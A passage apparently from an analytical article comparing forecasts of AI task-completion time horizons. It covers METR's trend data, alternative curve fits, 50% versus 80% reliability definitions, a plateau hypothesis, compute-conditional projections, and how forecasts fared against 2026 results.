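| Linear | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Slower or faster than exponential | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
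| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The curves fit the past data almost equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about six points, and their Brier scores (the average squared error of predicted probabilities) were all 0.067. Under the linear curve, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The saturating curve fitted the data about as well as the power law did. The power law's estimated exponent pointed to faster-than-exponential growth and seemed to rule out a slowdown, but this evidence against a slowdown holds only if growth follows a power law. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the prior distribution for that date.

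Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves wouldn't fit the earlier trend. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly faster power law were the best choices over the whole period. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and again found little difference in fit. The older systems introduced a bend that no single smooth curve followed well, and Moss did not test a line with a breakpoint.

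Moss thinks all the credible intervals are too narrow because the model treats human completion times as known. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had measured human times.

### The same systems at 80% reliability

An 80% time horizon depends on how quickly success falls with task length, as well as on the 50% time horizon. In METR's model,

80% time horizon = 50% time horizon ÷ 4^(1/β).

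Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, and a β of about 0.6. If β were 0.55, the 80% figure would fall by 19% and the 50% figure would not change. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve reduced recent 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

Moss distinguishes two 80% time horizons. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, and the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter, by roughly a factor of ten in Moss's model. Using the marginal horizon moves the average date for reaching one month from February 2029 to October 2030 under the linear curve, and from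 February 2028 to January 2029 under the quadratic.

Moss argued that METR overstates 80% time horizons because its numbers are for typical tasks. Kwa replied that METR's fit includes every attempt at tasks of a given length, so it is closer to the marginal definition. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method gives the typical figure. For a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated about 110 minutes under the typical definition and about 5 minutes under the marginal one. METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

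Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is correct. But his own Bayesian model gave 80% time horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent leading systems. He suspected that Moss's figures were low because Moss's model counts errors in estimated task lengths as real variation in difficulty. Barry calculated his time horizons using only tasks with measured human times.

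Anyone forecasting an 80% time horizon therefore has to specify the definition and the method. The estimates of 5 and 110 minutes for one existing system differ by 4.5 doublings, which is more than a year and a half of progress at Moss's doubling time.

### Mixing curves

An interval from one curve does not account for the possibility that another curve is right. In Moss's results, the linear and quadratic intervals for 125 years overlap by only nine months, and neither interval shows how far apart the two centres are.

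A forecaster can combine the curves in three steps:

1. Give each curve a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and publish them.
2. Choose a curve at random according to the weights, then draw a date from its forecast distribution.
3. Repeat many times and take the limits of the interval from all the draws together.

The variance of the result is

Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (m_k − m)²,

where w_k, σ_k and m_k are the weight, standard deviation and mean for curve k, and m is the weighted mean. The second sum is the disagreement between curves.

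Weighting Moss's linear, quadratic and power-law curves equally gives a standard deviation of 1.4 years for the 125-year date, compared with 0.6 years for the linear curve alone. Differences between the curves account for 62% of the variance. If each curve's distribution is roughly normal, the 95% interval for the mixture runs from mid-2028 to mid-2033. Averaging the three lower limits and the three upper limits would give late 2029 to early 2033, which is too narrow because it leaves out the differences between the curves.

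The saturating curve needs separate treatment because it almost never reaches the threshold. Giving it a weight of 20% and dividing the rest equally among the other curves moves the median from late 2030 to about August 2031 and leaves the 95% interval with no upper end. The forecaster can report the 80% chance of reaching the threshold, along with an interval for the date if it is reached.

Since the curves fit about equally well, the weights come mostly from judgement. Moss gives the example of a forecaster who puts half the weight on the quadratic and half on the power law. For a 125-year time horizon at 80% success, that forecaster's average date is about April 2031 under the marginal definition and June 2030 under the typical one. Using only the linear curve would move the marginal date to August 2034, so the choice of curve matters more here than the dispute over the definition.

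### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They used METR's original estimates for 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizon itself instead of its logarithm. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported an inflection far in the future.

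They also proposed a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can sustain rapid growth after an older one levels off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, the total levels off.

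The mean squared error, in squared minutes, was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are weak evidence because, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, they tested the curves on the data used to fit them, their two-part model has more parameters, and METR minimised errors on a log scale.

The scale matters because squared errors in minutes depend mostly on the newest systems. A 10% error on GPT-5's original 138 minutes adds 190 to the sum of squared errors, while a factor-of-two error on the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds at most 29. The S-curve can therefore fit recent values closely but miss early ones by large factors.

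In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects an S-curve because it had seen no slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

Later results are strong evidence against the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original time-horizon estimates near the date of that point were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, though with the newer task suite and a wide interval.

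The two-part model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026, so only the most recent results can test it. After June 2026, it allows at most one more doubling from reasoning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found no break in the exponential trend. Recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These results make an immediate plateau on such tasks unlikely, but they cover only a few months after the two forecasts diverge.

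METR's study of Anthropic found acceleration rather than a slowdown. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

A later version of the plateau paper, *Position*, makes the same argument and also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. The authors never presented the plateau as their own firm forecast. A forecaster can include it as one curve in a mixture, but after the 2026 results its ceiling has to be much higher than the 2025 data implied.

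### Forecasts conditional on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to METR's trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model makes three main assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, and compute is the only input that limits them.
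- Training and experimental compute grow in proportion to total research compute.

Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the time horizon must then be a power law in effective compute, which gives

future time horizon growth = c × future compute growth,

where both growth rates are on a log scale and c is the past ratio between them. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. For OpenAI, the two quantities had grown at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1.

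The researchers tested the power law within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variance, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains levelled off slightly at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

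The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press, for future compute. Growth stays close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the growth towards them happens after it begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would arrive one year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. Allowing for diminishing returns to compute lengthens the delays, so that a one-week time horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

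These dates are conditional on one compute path. To include uncertainty about compute, a forecaster can draw many paths, draw a value of c for each and convert every path to a time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web application that converts any single path. If the errors are independent, the variance of the log time horizon is approximately

c²σ_C² + G²σ_c² + σ²,

where G is the expected growth of log compute, σ_C is its standard error, σ_c is the standard error of c and σ is the scatter among systems.

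Suppose that research compute grows by 2.6 OOM over four years, with a standard deviation of 0.52 OOM, as in the earlier illustration for training runs. Let c be 1 with a standard error of 0.2, and let systems scatter by 0.15 OOM. For a fixed compute path, the 90% interval has a half-width of 0.89 OOM, a factor of 8. Uncertainty in compute widens this to 1.24 OOM, a factor of 17. A compute forecast that allows for a sudden slowdown would also extend the lower side of the interval.

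The value of c may be changing. Infobae reports that METR was sure the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in compute, and attributed about 80% of it, with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in development. The compute model leaves out this effect because it is built on the assumption that neither human nor AI labour limits progress. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI labour that improves with capability could change the results much more.

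### Forecasts compared with outcomes

If a working week is 40 hours, METR's November result is a rough test of the earlier forecasts. The table gives the 50% time horizon that each forecast implies for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The calculation for Moss's curve assumes a month is about 730 hours, because its dates would otherwise imply less ability than systems already had in 2025.

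| Forecast | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | At most 3 to 4.5 hours |
| METR's 196-day doubling time, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 7 hours |
| Moss's linear curve | About 15 hours |
| Fit to the seven systems above | 20 hours (90% interval 7 to 57) |
| Reported result | About 40 hours |

Every central forecast was too low. The fit to seven systems was low by a factor of two, though its interval contained the result. METR's long-run trend was low by a factor of nearly six. These comparisons all depend on one outcome, so they aren't four separate tests. The outcome is also approximate and comes from a new task suite. The previous change of suite altered the measured growth rate.

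METR's original paper forecast that by 2030 AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR's month is 167 working hours, about two doublings above 40 hours. AI systems would reach that level around April 2027 at the reported 3.6-month doubling time, or October 2027 at the 196-day one. For tasks like those in METR's suite, 2030 therefore looks too late.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a hindcast with the same kind of error. A straight line fitted to frontier capability up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. The researchers chose that date as the worst case for the method, so the miss is weak evidence of its usual accuracy.

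Forecasts for everyday work have instead been too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than implied by METR's trend or by the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid progress. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them.

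The new METR results support part of that argument. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An interval for METR's time horizon can therefore be accurate for checkable tasks but greatly overstate AI capability in research that depends on judgement. The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam's comparison covers only a few months and Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.
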